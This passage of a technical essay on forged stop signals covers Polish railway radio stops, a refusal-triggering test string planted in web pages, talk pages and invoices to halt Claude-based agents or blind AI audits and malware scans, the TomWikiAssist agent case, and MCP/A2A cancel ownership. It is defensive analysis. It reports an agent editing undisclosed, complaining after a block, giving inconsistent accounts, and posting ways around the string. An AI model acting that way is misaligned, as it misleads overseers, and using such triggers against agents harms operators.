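Poland's audit office also credited the open signal with preventing 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and mid-2017. Over the same period, the operator recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses, about 32 for each accident prevented.

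### When to obey a stop that may be false

Let *p* be the probability that a stop is genuine, C_false the cost of obeying a false one and C_missed the cost of ignoring a genuine one. A receiver that obeys has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it ignores the stop, its expected cost is *p* × C_missed. Obeying is therefore better when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

Suppose, for illustration, that obeying a false stop does 10 units of harm and ignoring a real one does 1,000. The threshold is then 10/1,010, or about 1%, so a train should obey even if 98 of every 100 stops are false.

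The real value of *p* is low, but higher than that. *Raport roczny za rok 2024*, the annual report of Poland's rail accident commission (Państwowa Komisja Badania Wypadków Kolejowych), counts every recorded use of the signal on the main network and separates the justified ones. The percentages and the 2023 figure for outside senders are calculated from the report's other numbers.

| Uses of the signal | 2023 | 2024 |
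|---|---|---|
| From outside the railway | 676 | 806 |
| By railway staff, unjustified | 110 | 164 |
| By railway staff, justified | 70 | 63 |
| Total | 856 | 1,033 |
| Justified share (*p*) | 8.2% | 6.1% |

At the 2024 rate, obeying is the better policy if a missed stop does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false one. That seems likely when a missed stop would lead to a collision, though some of the 63 justified stops may have prevented only minor incidents.

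This supports obeying stops that a train cannot verify. It doesn't show that a railway should leave its stops unverifiable. At best, authentication would have removed the 806 outside stops in 2024. But some fraction *f* of the 63 justified stops would have failed for want of a working key. Authentication is worth having if

806 × C_false > *f* × 63 × C_missed

With the illustrative costs of 10 and 1,000, this holds for any *f* below about 13%, so a key system that lost 5% of genuine stops would still be an improvement. If a missed stop costs 10,000, the limit falls to 1.3%, and the same key system would do more harm than good. An open signal is therefore justified only if *p* is above the threshold and either the cost of a missed stop is extremely high or keys are unreliable.

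Authentication also would not have prevented the 164 unjustified stops sent by the railway's own staff. Even if no outsider could send a stop, only 28% of those sent in 2024 would have been justified.

### What an attacker does to the odds

Anyone who can send stops freely can lower *p*, which has so far been treated as a fixed property of the railway, by sending false ones. With 63 genuine stops a year and a threshold of 1%, about 6,300 false stops would bring *p* down to the threshold, six and a half times as many as Poland had in 2024.

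Far fewer false stops can make the signal unreliable if they are concentrated in one place on one night. While the Szczecin attacker was transmitting, nearly every stop signal that trains received there was false. A railway could reasonably have told its drivers to ignore the signal until the attack ended, but they would then have ignored a genuine warning too. An attacker who wanted to cause a collision could first send false stops until drivers were told to ignore the signal.

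Radio limits this somewhat, because the sender has to be within range of the trains and each transmission gives investigators another chance to find the source. Finding it can still take a long time. ABW (2025), Poland's internal security agency, announced the arrest in Wrocław on 3 April 2025 of a 57-year-old man who, it said, had been stopping trains for more than a year. The agency needed help from the police, the telecoms regulator and several other services, and caught him as he was trying to stop another train.

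An agent that accepts unsigned stops over the internet lacks even this protection. A forger in another country can send it thousands of forged stops a second at almost no cost, so *p* would be close to zero once anyone attacked. The railway's argument for obeying would then fail, unless missing a real stop were almost infinitely harmful.

False stops may also change how people respond to real ones. Radio-Stop applies the brakes automatically, so a driver can't ignore it, but people still decide when the train moves again. At Łapy the trains were moving within minutes. That is a good recovery from a false alarm, but staff who get used to restarting quickly may check less carefully when something really is on the line. This effect is hard to measure, but if it exists, C_false should include both the delay and the harm caused when staff later restart a train too soon after a genuine stop.

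Stopping a train can also be dangerous. The man in Wrocław had halted trains on bridges, which the agency said created a risk of a large-scale disaster. The operator's assurance in August 2023 may still have been correct for the places where those trains stopped. But an attacker can choose the place, so the average harm from a false stop is a poor guide to the harm from an attack. If the harm from a stop on a bridge were 200 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 1% to about 17%, well above the actual *p*.

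Some attackers profit from the stop. According to the rail regulator's report for 2018, thieves halted freight trains to steal fuel and aggregates. Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also cause a loss. If the restaurant's buying agent is halted after it has paid for the fish but before it has arranged delivery, the restaurant has spent the money and has no fish.

### The replacement radio

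Poland has chosen to fix the problem by replacing the old radio with GSM-R, a digital mobile network for railways. PKP PLK, the rail network operator, describes the risk of an unauthorised stop as one of the main flaws of the existing system and says GSM-R greatly reduces it.

The operator chose a contractor for GSM-R in 2017, but TVN24's *W przyszłym roku pociągi przyspieszą do 250 km/h* (2025) reported at the end of 2025 that the system was working on less than 10% of the network, with completion forecast for 2030. In December 2025 the operator and the contractors settled a long dispute. Muratorplus' *Wielki kontrakt na kolei* (2026) reports that the settlement, worth more than 2.4 billion złoty, leaves out some of the lines in the original plan, partly because a successor to GSM-R is coming. The article carries a note that it was written with AI, so its details deserve some caution. Telecompaper's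 *Polish railway carrier PKP PLK gets 9 bids for contract* also describes a separate contract, worth 735 million złoty, to extend the network and finish work already begun.

*PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* (netTG.pl, 2026) reports that the operator completed its GSM-R tests in 2026 on the Central Rail Line, one of the country's main routes. Trains on lines that don't yet have GSM-R still depend on the old radio, and outsiders can still stop them.

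Dependence on a digital network carries its own risk. On the evening of 23 June 2026, a failure of Germany's digital railway radio halted trains across the country for about two hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). Holding the trains was the cautious response to losing contact with them. Although nobody forged a signal, the stoppage was wider than any caused by the forged signals in Poland in August 2023.

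### Between obeying and ignoring

One option between fully obeying unsigned stops and ignoring them is to limit how much a single stop can do, which reduces the harm from a false one (C_false). If C_false falls from 10 to 1, the threshold falls from about 1% to 0.1%, and obeying remains worthwhile with ten times as many forgeries.

Radio-Stop has a natural limit of this kind, because a transmitter reaches only the trains around it. Its effect can also be short. The trains at Łapy lost a few minutes, whereas one forged Kiss-o'-Death could silence an NTP client for 36 hours. But a series of stops can cause a longer delay, and the attack at Szczecin held up traffic for about two and a half hours. Agents have no equivalent of radio range, so their designers have to set a boundary. They might, for example, let an unsigned stop pause one task but never all of a company's agents. A bystander who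 saw every agent misbehaving then couldn't stop them all at once.

Another option is a temporary pause that lapses unless an authenticated order confirms it. For example, when the restaurant's buying agent receives an unsigned stop, it could make no new payments for 60 seconds and ask the restaurant's gateway, over an authenticated connection, whether the stop is real. If the gateway returns a signed stop order, the agent stays halted. Otherwise it resumes payments. A person without a key can still interrupt a bad purchase long enough for someone with a key to look at it, while each forged stop delays payments by only a minute.

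The forger can send another stop as soon as the minute is up. To prevent an endless pause, the agent could ignore unsigned stops for nine minutes after each pause, so that forgeries waste at most a tenth of its time. But an attacker could then trigger a pause, wait for it to end, and have nine minutes in which only signed stops work and no honest bystander can interrupt the agent. The pause must also last longer than the gateway takes to answer, and an intermediary who can hold back that answer for a minute can make the agent resume despite a genuine order.

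A pause that expires automatically is safe only if the work can safely continue when nobody answers. A train that has stopped for an obstacle shouldn't start again just because a busy dispatcher hasn't answered.

For such cases the designer can let anyone send a stop signal but require authentication to resume. A missing key then causes a longer delay rather than the collision that could follow if stopping required a key, so the loss is closer to C_false than to C_missed. Authenticating the resume signal also prevents an attacker from cancelling a genuine stop with a forged all-clear.

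The drawback is that every forged stop lasts until someone with a key responds. On a railway with dispatchers on duty day and night, that may take minutes. A buying agent that receives a forged stop at midnight could stay halted until the restaurant's manager arrives in the morning, when the fish market may already have closed.

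## The test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic published a string of characters as a testing aid for developers who used its language model, Claude. A person could stop an agent that used Claude just by putting the string where the agent would read it. Stopping a Polish train, by comparison, required a radio transmitter within range of the train. By May 2026 the string no longer worked.

### What the string was for

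Anthropic runs classifiers that check Claude's conversations for policy violations while Claude is answering. When a classifier flags a violation, Anthropic's programming interface (API) cuts the answer off and sets a field called stop_reason to "refusal". Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* explains that this began with the Claude 4 models and that the refusal includes no message for the user. The developer's program, which may already have displayed part of the answer, has to recognise the refusal, explain it to the user and clean up the conversation.

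Developers needed a way to test that code. Provoking a real refusal would have meant writing prompts that break Anthropic's rules, and the classifier might not have flagged them. In September 2025 the page therefore included a fixed string that triggered a refusal every time.

*The Refusal String Attack* (tom), a blog post by an AI agent that the string later stopped, compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately flag so that users can test their scanners. The comparison only partly fits, because an antivirus program usually isolates the EICAR file and lets the computer keep running, while Claude's refusal ended the whole answer and often the job that depended on it.

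### How text became a halt signal

The string could work in any text that a program passed to Claude, including documents, web pages and the results of tool calls. Suppose the restaurant's buying agent uses Claude, and a fish supplier's product page contains the string:

1. The agent sends Claude the order and a list of tools. Claude asks for the supplier's page.
2. The agent fetches the page and sends a second request, which contains the order, Claude's reply and the page. The API detects the string and returns a refusal.
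3. The agent tries again. Claude keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the agent resends the whole conversation, including the page, and gets another refusal.

The third step repeats until somebody removes the page from the conversation, as Anthropic's documentation warned. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that if a program saves and reloads conversations, one copy of the string blocks every later request, even after the original session ends, until an operator steps in. In a shared chat, any participant can block it for the others.

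The sample code in Anthropic's current documentation empties the entire conversation after a refusal. That is fine for a simple chatbot, but a buying agent that had just paid for the fish would lose its record of the payment and might order the fish again. The agent should either remove only the supplier's page or keep a list of payments outside the conversation.

The refusal was an induced signal, like the Kiss-o'-Death that a time server sends after an attacker has forged queries in a client's name. It came from Anthropic, over an encrypted connection, in reply to the agent's own request, so authenticating the reply would not have helped. The API had already made the mistake of treating the string as a developer's test order, regardless of who had written it. Even a bare A2A cancel request specifies a task, but the string specified no target and never expired. One copy on a public page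 could stop every unprotected agent that used Claude to read the page.

Frichette regards this as a risk in how developers use Claude, not a vulnerability in Claude, because the problem arises when a developer puts untrusted text into the prompt. That seems a little generous to Anthropic. An agent that browses the web can't avoid reading untrusted text, and Anthropic could have put the test order in a separate field of the request, which the author of a web page can't fill in.

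### Websites that turned Claude away

Some people used the string to keep Claude off their websites. Aphyr, who writes a technical blog, was getting a lot of spam from language models and added the string to every page, hoping to reduce it. When asked about one of those pages, Claude's chat service paused the conversation with a notice that its safety filters had flagged it. The method was somewhat unreliable. In Aphyr's tests it worked only where the page marked the string as computer code, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the latest one.

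A site owner has a good claim to decide which programs may read the site. But besides withholding the page, the string ended the visitor's conversation, whatever else they were discussing. It was also poorly targeted, because a spammer who visits thousands of sites has a reason to filter it out, whereas somebody who asks Claude to explain a blog post has probably never heard of it.

Aphyr's readers anticipated some of this. One complained that publicity would lead someone to release a tool that removes the string. Another predicted that Anthropic would soon delete it from the documentation and stop accepting it from ordinary input. A third asked whether the string could keep Claude from working on a software project if the owner put it in the project's files. Aphyr thought it could and was inclined to try it.

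### Stopped checks that look complete

A halt signal can also protect an attacker from inspection. Frichette's page links to a case of malware that used the technique, presumably so that Claude would refuse if an analyst asked it to examine the file. An automated system may not notice that the analysis is missing, though a human analyst would.

Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an audit in which a language model reads a document and then decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, perhaps in a footer or a pasted log, the call ends before the model chooses a check, so no tool runs and the system collects no evidence. Unless the controlling program treats the refusal as an error, its record of the run can look like a normal completion. Other text can also cause refusals, but Olejnik notes that those depend on policy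 and context, so they are less reliable for an attacker.

Refusals are easy to overlook in Anthropic's API. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so an operator who monitors only error rates won't see it. In a batch of requests, the API marks the refused ones as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, which is still in beta, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", which normally means that the model finished its answer, so the program has to check a second field as well.

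Suppose the restaurant has Claude check 1,000 supplier invoices for overcharging. Three suppliers who overcharge add text to their invoices that triggers a refusal. The API marks all 1,000 results "succeeded", and the restaurant's program lists every invoice in which Claude found a problem. Those three invoices aren't on the list, so the restaurant pays them.

This program fails open, because it approves an invoice when the check didn't finish. A safer program would approve an invoice only if the result contained an explicit verdict on that invoice. A refusal, a timeout or a partial answer would leave the invoice unapproved. Olejnik recommends recording such a case as "assessment incomplete" and trying again by a route that doesn't use a language model. This takes more resources, and a supplier who can trigger refusals at will can fill up the queue of invoices that need a second check.

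### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026 the string stopped an agent that was editing Wikipedia. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that an account of that name began editing in the first week of the month and created several articles. On 6 March volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it. The account then disclosed that an AI agent using Claude was running it. *Being Flagged* (tom, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, concedes that the account should have disclosed this at the start.

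An editor posted the string on the account's talk page, where Wikipedia users leave each other messages. According to *The Refusal String Attack*, the editor commented, "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch". The Wikipedian reports that the string silenced the agent. Another editor then blocked the account, which had no approval to run as a bot.

*What Pausing Tells You* (tom, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, describes the effect from the operator's side. It reports that every scheduled run failed. The logs showed usage policy violations instead of errors, so the first suspect was the agent's Wikipedia editing, but removing that from its goals didn't help. Pausing the whole schedule for twelve hours on 7 March ended the violations, which narrowed the search to the scheduled runs and led to the string on the talk page.

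According to the blog's earlier post, the runs kept failing because each one fetched the talk page. *The Refusal String Attack* adds that the runs shared a stored context that already contained the string. The stored context better explains why the failures continued after Wikipedia was no longer one of the agent's goals. The operator fixed the problem by clearing the stored context and having the program replace the string before it reached Claude.

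A few days later the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what the agent was for. The agent replied at length and named its alleged operator. Another editor posted the string again, but it had no effect this time. The agent then posted a complaint calling the string "targeted interference with a contributor's ability to participate" in a discussion. An administrator responded by revoking its access to the talk page.

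Reports disagree about whether the string worked. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that it didn't. In *The Interrogation* (tom, 2026), a blog post of 12 March, the agent also claims the string had no effect on its responses, although the agent's post of 8 March described every run dying. The accounts are consistent if Gizmodo and the later post describe only the second attempt.

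The best evidence for this is the operator's public code history. The Wikipedian reports that an editor found a change there between the two attempts. The agent's silence on Wikipedia is weaker evidence, because the block came soon after the string and could partly explain the silence. The blog also calls for some caution, because a language model wrote it and Gizmodo reports that the operator, Bryan Jacobs, "might have suggested" that the agent write about Wikipedia.

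### Who had the right to stop it?

Wikipedia's editors were entitled to block the agent, which was editing without the approval that bots need. Even *The Interrogation* calls the block fair. A block also provides most of the information that a receiver should look for in a halt signal. Wikipedia's software records which administrator issued it and checks whether that administrator may do so. The block applies to one account on one website, and the account's owner can appeal.

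The editor's string also stopped the agent's work outside Wikipedia. According to *What Pausing Tells You*, the same scheduled program handled the agent's blog, GitHub, Gmail and account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The editor probably didn't know this work existed, and Wikipedia's rules give editors no authority over someone else's email.

Other readers of the talk page who asked Claude to summarise the discussion could have lost their conversations in the same way. This is realistic, since The Wikipedian's author used Claude to analyse long talk pages for the article on TomWikiAssist.

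The editor has a partial defense. They posted text on Wikipedia, and the operator's program fetched it and passed it to Claude. Nobody broke into the operator's computer, and operators who let an agent read public pages accept that some of those pages will contain text they don't want. But the comment about the kill switch makes the editor's purpose clear, and the operator's carelessness doesn't give the editor a right to stop unrelated work.

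A better defence is that the editor was a bystander in an emergency, since the agent's operator was unknown and Wikipedia had no agreed way to reach them. This defence would be stronger if the agent had been sending payments or attacking computers, because a stop from any bystander might then have been worth the disruption. Here, an administrator could block the account within minutes, and editors can revert bad articles.

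The operator spent about twelve hours debugging this stop. If ignoring a justified stop would have given the editors two extra hours of cleanup, the rule from the railway case puts the threshold at 12/(12 + 2), or about 86%. An agent should obey such a string only if at least 86% of the people who post it have a good reason. An agent that reads the open web, where spammers and malware authors can also post, can't expect a share close to that.

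A block works less well if the operator keeps opening new accounts. Later in March, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, which ignored warnings and edited through residential proxies (relays that make its traffic look like that of home users). Editors have more reason to want a stop signal that reaches the agent itself in such cases, but the string was a poor candidate because an operator who uses proxies can also filter it out. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that TomWikiAssist's agent had already posted ways to get around the string on Moltbook.

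Operators could give outsiders a better way to stop an agent by listing an address for stop requests on its user page. A request from a Wikipedia editor could quickly pause the agent's Wikipedia tasks and alert the operator, while the agent carried on with its email.

### After the patch

Frichette added a note to his page saying that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026 and that the string no longer triggers a refusal. He doesn't describe what Anthropic changed. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation page, *Streaming refusals*, doesn't include the string, and neither does the current page. Developers can still test their programs without the string by writing test code that returns a recorded refusal in place of the API's real response.

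The patch removed the most predictable trigger, but content can still cause refusals. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* described spyware containing text meant to deter AI tools from examining it. Conventional detection methods still work on such files. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* warns that a scanner becomes unsafe if it treats "no answer" as "nothing found". *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that content can also stall AI-based safety checks.

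Developers' first defence was to filter out known triggers. A coding session published on Traces shows that the makers of Clawdbot, an agent program later renamed OpenClaw, added a filter on 21 January 2026 to stop the string from "poisoning session transcripts". It replaced the string with a harmless phrase marked as redacted, so that anyone reading the transcript could see that something had been removed. But the filter covered only the prompt that started a run, and web pages that the agent fetched later needed a separate one.

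The agent behind TomWikiAssist proposed a filter for NanoClaw, the program that its blog names as its own. The proposal, *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (clawtom, 2026), was meant to clean web pages and search results before the model read them. A reviewer found that the filter removed the string but returned the cleaned page under field names that the software didn't recognise, so the software silently ignored it and passed on the original. According to the proposal's description, the filter had caught the string in the attack on Wikipedia, but the operator's earlier fix is a likelier explanation. A new version on 14 March corrected the field names and also matched the string regardless of capitalisation.

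A simple test would have caught the original error by placing a harmless marker in a web page and checking whether the filter removed it before the page reached the model. But even a working filter can remove only text its author thought of, so it can't catch every passage that might trigger a classifier.

Recording refusals properly covers more cases, because it doesn't depend on knowing the trigger. It has also become easier. Anthropic's *Stop reasons* explains that programs built with the company's agent toolkit can now read a refusal from the final result, whereas developers previously had to search the stream of partial messages. Refusals from the API now also include a policy category and a short explanation. These details might have shortened the twelve-hour search in March, although they don't identify the page that caused the refusal. Frichette suggests that operators quarantine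 sessions with repeated refusals and set an alert for a sudden rise in refusals.

Anthropic also recommends sending a refused request to a different Claude model, which helps if the second model accepts text that the first one rejected. This probably would not have worked with the test string, because it affected Claude models generally.

Isolation limits the damage from a refusal. Olejnik advises keeping the state of each job separate, so that one refused document can't stop the rest of a batch. An agent can similarly open a separate session to read each web page and return a summary. If a supplier's page triggers a refusal, that session ends and the main session receives only a notice that the page was unreadable. The buying agent can then try another supplier, and it still has its record of what it has paid for.

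The extra sessions take more time and money, and the main session loses any detail that the summary leaves out. The summary also contains some of what the page's author wrote, so it can still bring a forged approval into the main session.

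## Cancel messages in the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Unlike the string that stopped Claude, a cancel message in MCP or A2A identifies one piece of work by an ID, which limits the damage from a forgery. But a server with many clients also has to check that the work belongs to the client that wants to cancel it. When MCP's rules on this changed in July 2026, they lost a requirement to check ownership.

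### What an MCP cancel message contains

Suppose the restaurant's buying agent has asked the wholesaler's server to place an order and no longer wants it. The agent sends:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/cancelled",
  "params": {
    "requestId": "47",
    "reason": "Menu changed"
  }
}
```

A cancel message can include a reason, which the receiver may log or display. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) calls the message "fire and forget" because the receiver doesn't reply to it. The receiver should stop the work, free the resources and send no answer to the original request. It may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request ID, has already finished the work or can't stop it.

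Without a reply, the buying agent can't tell which of these happened. If the cancel message arrives just after the server has placed the order, the order stands. The server's confirmation may already be on its way, but under the protocol, the client should ignore any answer that arrives after a cancel. An agent that did this could buy fish and have no record of the purchase, so it should ask the server about the order in a separate request.

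MCP's cancel message has no issuer, nonce, expiry time or authentication tag, so the receiver has to rely mostly on the connection to judge whether the message is genuine. MCP has two main types of connection, stdio and HTTP. With stdio, the client starts the server as a program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output. Normally nobody else can write to this channel. With HTTP, TLS protects the connection and an access token can identify the client.

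If only one client uses the connection, the receiver just has to check that the ID matches a request in progress. Replaying an old cancel message does nothing once the request it names has ended, as long as the client doesn't reuse the ID.

### Who may cancel what

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2025), from the June 2025 revision, let either side cancel a request. The protocol's November 2025 rules, published with the task feature, also let either side cancel, but only requests it had issued itself. Servers needed the right to cancel because they could send requests too, for instance to have the client ask its user a question. The wholesaler's server could withdraw such a question, but it couldn't use a cancel message to withdraw the restaurant's order.

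Under the revision of 28 July 2026, servers can no longer send requests to clients. A server that needs more information returns a result marked "input_required", and the client repeats its original call with the answers. Servers therefore have no requests to cancel, and a server may send a cancel message only to announce that it is closing a subscription, the stream through which a client receives notices of changes.

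The July revision adopted these rules from an earlier draft published by Model Context Protocol. The official SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new revision from the first day, according to Model Context Protocol. Programs built for the 2025 revisions still follow the old rules, so a gateway may have to handle both.

### When a lost connection counts as an order

The July revision also changed how a client cancels over HTTP. The server answers each request through its own response stream, and the client cancels by closing that stream before the answer is complete. The server must treat any disconnection by the client as a cancellation, and needs no message or ID. Over stdio, requests don't have separate streams, so the client still sends the message shown above.

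This is a good defence against other clients, because one restaurant's buying agent can't close another restaurant's connection. But a server can't distinguish a deliberate cancel from a network fault. A proxy that closes connections after 60 idle seconds would cancel every tool call that sends no data for longer than that. An intermediary could always cut a connection, but it can now stop an order that way, because the cut signals the server to stop work.

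Clients used to be able to resume a broken stream. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in its list of changes that a break now loses the request and the client must send it again under a new ID. If the server placed the order just before the connection failed, the second request could buy the fish twice. The wholesaler can prevent this by asking for the restaurant's own order number with each order and refusing duplicates. The protocol's request ID wouldn't work here because it changes with each retry.

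The effect of a disconnection can also depend on how a developer configures the server. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, a page of the C# kit's documentation, explains that the kit passes each tool a signal that indicates when to stop. In stateless mode, the signal depends on the HTTP request, so a disconnection stops the tool. In stateful mode, it depends on the session, which can outlast a single connection.

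Clients cancel requests that take too long. The Model Context Protocol recommends a timeout for every request, and a client may restart the timeout whenever the server reports progress. A dishonest server could use false progress reports to keep a client waiting indefinitely, so the protocol also recommends a maximum wait that progress reports cannot extend.

### One gateway, several clients

Suppose the wholesaler runs a gateway for the buying agents of many restaurants. The gateway authenticates each agent, then passes all their messages to one order server over stdio. The order server therefore has a single client, the gateway, and can't identify which restaurant sent a message.

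If the gateway passes request IDs on unchanged and the agents number their requests from 1, two restaurants may both have a request 47 in progress, and either could stop the other's order by accident. An attacker with an account at the gateway could also send cancel messages for every number from 1 to 10,000. The server ignores unknown IDs without returning an error, so wrong guesses don't hinder the attacker and may not alert anyone.

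Random IDs prevent both the accidents and the guessing. The usual random identifier, a version 4 UUID, has 122 random bits. With 1,000 requests in progress, an attacker who made a billion guesses would have about one chance in 5 × 10²⁴ of matching any of their IDs.

But a random ID protects the request only while it stays secret. The gateway may write it to a log that the wholesaler's support staff and an outside monitoring company can read. Someone may paste it into a bug report. Anyone who can send messages through the gateway and finds the ID before the request ends can cancel the order.

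The gateway can close both gaps by checking who owns the request:

1. When a request arrives, the gateway records the authenticated client, the client's ID for the request, and a new ID that it will use with the order server.
2. When a cancel message arrives, the gateway looks up the combination of client and ID.
3. If it finds a match, it sends the order server a cancel message with the new ID. Otherwise it drops the message.

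Another restaurant can now guess or steal the ID but can't use it. Even sequential numbers are safe, because the gateway records 47 from one restaurant and 47 from another as separate entries. The gateway has to check ownership, because every cancel message reaches the order server from the same client and would pass a check there.

The check depends on the gateway authenticating its clients correctly. Louck and colleagues also tested CORAL, a system for collaboration between agents. They judged its architecture robust but found authentication and authorisation failures in the gateway of its public implementation. Two kitchens that share a credential also look like the same owner, so each can cancel the other's orders.

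### Tasks that outlast the connection

A leaked request ID is often useless because most requests finish within seconds. But for jobs that take hours, an MCP server can return a task ID immediately and let the client ask for the result later, perhaps over a new connection. The server can no longer infer the task's owner from the connection.

Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced tasks as an experimental feature in November 2025. A server that receives an authorization context, meaning the account or permission behind a request, must bind the task to that context and reject cancel requests from any other. Servers without such a context, such as some that serve only one user, must generate secure random task IDs and should consider deleting tasks sooner.

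The rule covered only tasks. In December 2025, kevinswiber (2025) asked in *Questions about MCP Tasks* whether that was intentional, since other stateful parts of the protocol, such as progress tokens, also need binding when one server has many customers.

The November rules could also make a task's status misleading. The server had to mark a task as cancelled before it answered the cancel request, and keep that status even if the work later finished. The wholesaler could therefore ship an order that its server listed as cancelled.

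In July 2026, tasks moved to a separate extension with different rules. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancel request but doesn't have to stop the work. If the work finishes first, the task's status may become "completed". This is more accurate than the old rule, but the client may delete all its information about the task as soon as it sends the cancel request. The buying agent should keep the task ID and check the status until the task ends.

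### The ownership rule that disappeared

The extension doesn't require servers to check who owns a task. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by a researcher at the AI security testing company Mindgard, reports that words such as "auth", "owner" and "identity" don't appear in the extension's text. The extension requires task IDs to be unguessable and lets servers use them as bearer tokens, which grant access to whoever holds them.

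The proposal behind the extension contained an ownership rule. It required "authentication and authorization checks on each task-related request" to ensure the client had permission to access the task. The extension omits this rule but repeats the proposal's other three security points word for word. The maintainers accepted the proposal as final on 15 May 2026, according to *ext/tasks*, a library that implements it. Model Context Protocol now keeps the proposal only as a historical record and refers readers to the current specification for the binding requirements.

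Mindgard found no sign that anybody deleted the ownership rule later. The change that added the rule to the proposal also created the extension's text without it. The project's conformance tests list the rule but exclude it, because they examine only messages, which don't show how a server checks permissions. They exclude the rule on unguessable IDs for a similar reason, yet that rule is still in the extension. Mindgard concludes that somebody probably left the ownership rule out by mistake, which seems the best explanation.

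Removing sessions from MCP made the gap more serious. Before that, a server could have bound a task to the session that created it. According to both the accepted proposal and the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, a server without sessions has no other natural scope that it can define alone. If the server can't bind tasks to callers either, a task's ID is its only protection.

The client must put the task ID in an HTTP header on every request about a task, so that load balancers can send the request to the right machine. Any proxy that decrypts the traffic can read the header, and many proxies log headers. Mindgard warns that someone who obtains the ID can read the task's result, answer questions that the server meant for the owner, or cancel the task.

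MCP's core specification requires a server to check that each access token was issued for that server and to make sure that "no data is returned to unauthorized parties". Mindgard argues that a server can check every token correctly and still let one customer use another's task. The rule about unauthorised parties arguably forbids letting one customer read another's results, but it doesn't help against a forged cancel request, because the server returns no data, only an empty acknowledgement.

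Two of Mindgard's other criticisms are somewhat overstated. Mindgard claims that even a careful developer can't avoid revealing whether a task exists, because the extension defines no error for a task that belongs to someone else. But the developer can return the same error as for a task that doesn't exist, as Mindgard itself recommends and Ghumare recommends for A2A. Mindgard also claims that version 1 UUIDs, which contain the time of creation, satisfy the rule on unguessable IDs. The rule sets no minimum number of random bits, but it requires that a third party be unable to guess the ID, and a timestamp makes guessing easier.

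According to *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026), Mindgard discovered the problem on 27 July, the day before the release, and reported it to the maintainers on 30 July. Mindgard published its findings on 20 August and did not report an attack. The extension allows servers to check ownership, and careful developers will. But the only instructions in the official Model Context Protocol guide for server developers are to acknowledge cancel requests and honour them when possible, so someone who follows it step by step won't add the check.

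Mindgard advises servers to authorise every task request against the authenticated user, including requests to subscribe to a task's updates. It also recommends tying a task's lifetime to that of the credential that created it. Otherwise, a restaurant could dismiss an employee and revoke their access while a purchase they started keeps running under a task ID they still have.

### Cancelling a task in A2A

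In A2A, a client cancels a task with the CancelTask operation. Over plain HTTP, this is a POST request to an address ending in `/tasks/{id}:cancel`, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The address identifies the task, so the request needs no further content. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for one of Google's A2A services, requires the body to be empty.

A2A has the rule that MCP's task extension lacks. AGNTCY explains that version 1.0 requires the server to authorise every operation and limit it to what the caller may access. For CancelTask, the server must check authorisation before it runs any query that might reveal whether the task exists. Another customer of the buying agent therefore cannot use the kitchen agent's task ID, even if it leaks.

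The rule doesn't define ownership, so the developer has to decide what a caller may access. If each agent may cancel only the tasks it created, the restaurant's manager can't stop an order that the kitchen agent placed. If anyone with a restaurant account may cancel its tasks, a compromised stock-taking agent can stop every delivery. Developers can avoid both problems by recording the restaurant and the agent separately and giving the manager permission to cancel any of the restaurant's tasks.

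Permissions in existing software often cover more than cancelling a particular task. Google's service requires an OAuth scope, a label on an access token that states what kinds of operation the token allows. A scope doesn't identify a particular task, so the server still has to compare the task's owner with the caller. Agno, a framework for building agents, uses the same permission to run agents and to cancel their tasks, according to *Cancel Agent Task* in its documentation. An operator who lets a safety monitor cancel tasks must therefore also let it run agents.

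Agno takes the caller's identity from the authenticated credentials, and a user ID that the caller writes in a header can't override it. Tenants, the separate customers of a shared service, need the same protection. Google's cancel address can include a tenant name that the caller supplies. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, tells operators to bind tenants to authenticated callers, because otherwise a caller could write another customer's name.

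Version 1.0 also replaced more complex identifiers with plain UUIDs, according to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. Whether an attacker can guess a UUID depends on how the server generates it, but guessable UUIDs matter less when the server checks ownership.

A signed Agent Card can help the sender of a cancel request, here the kitchen agent, confirm that it is sending the request to the right place. It doesn't help the receiver, the buying agent, identify who sent the request.

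| Cancel signal | What identifies the work | What the text requires of the sender |
|---|---|---|
| MCP request, 2025 revisions | Request ID | Must have issued the request |
| MCP request over stdio, July 2026 | Request ID | Must be the client that issued the request |
| MCP request over HTTP, July 2026 | The response stream | Must close its own stream |
| MCP task, November 2025 | Task ID | Must have the creator's authorization context, if the server receives one |
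| MCP task, July 2026 | Task ID | Nothing about ownership |
| A2A 1.0 task | Task ID | Must pass an access check |

Louck and colleagues assessed A2A from published literature without testing any software, so their study can't show how many A2A servers make the check the specification requires.

### How much of MCP the software kits implement

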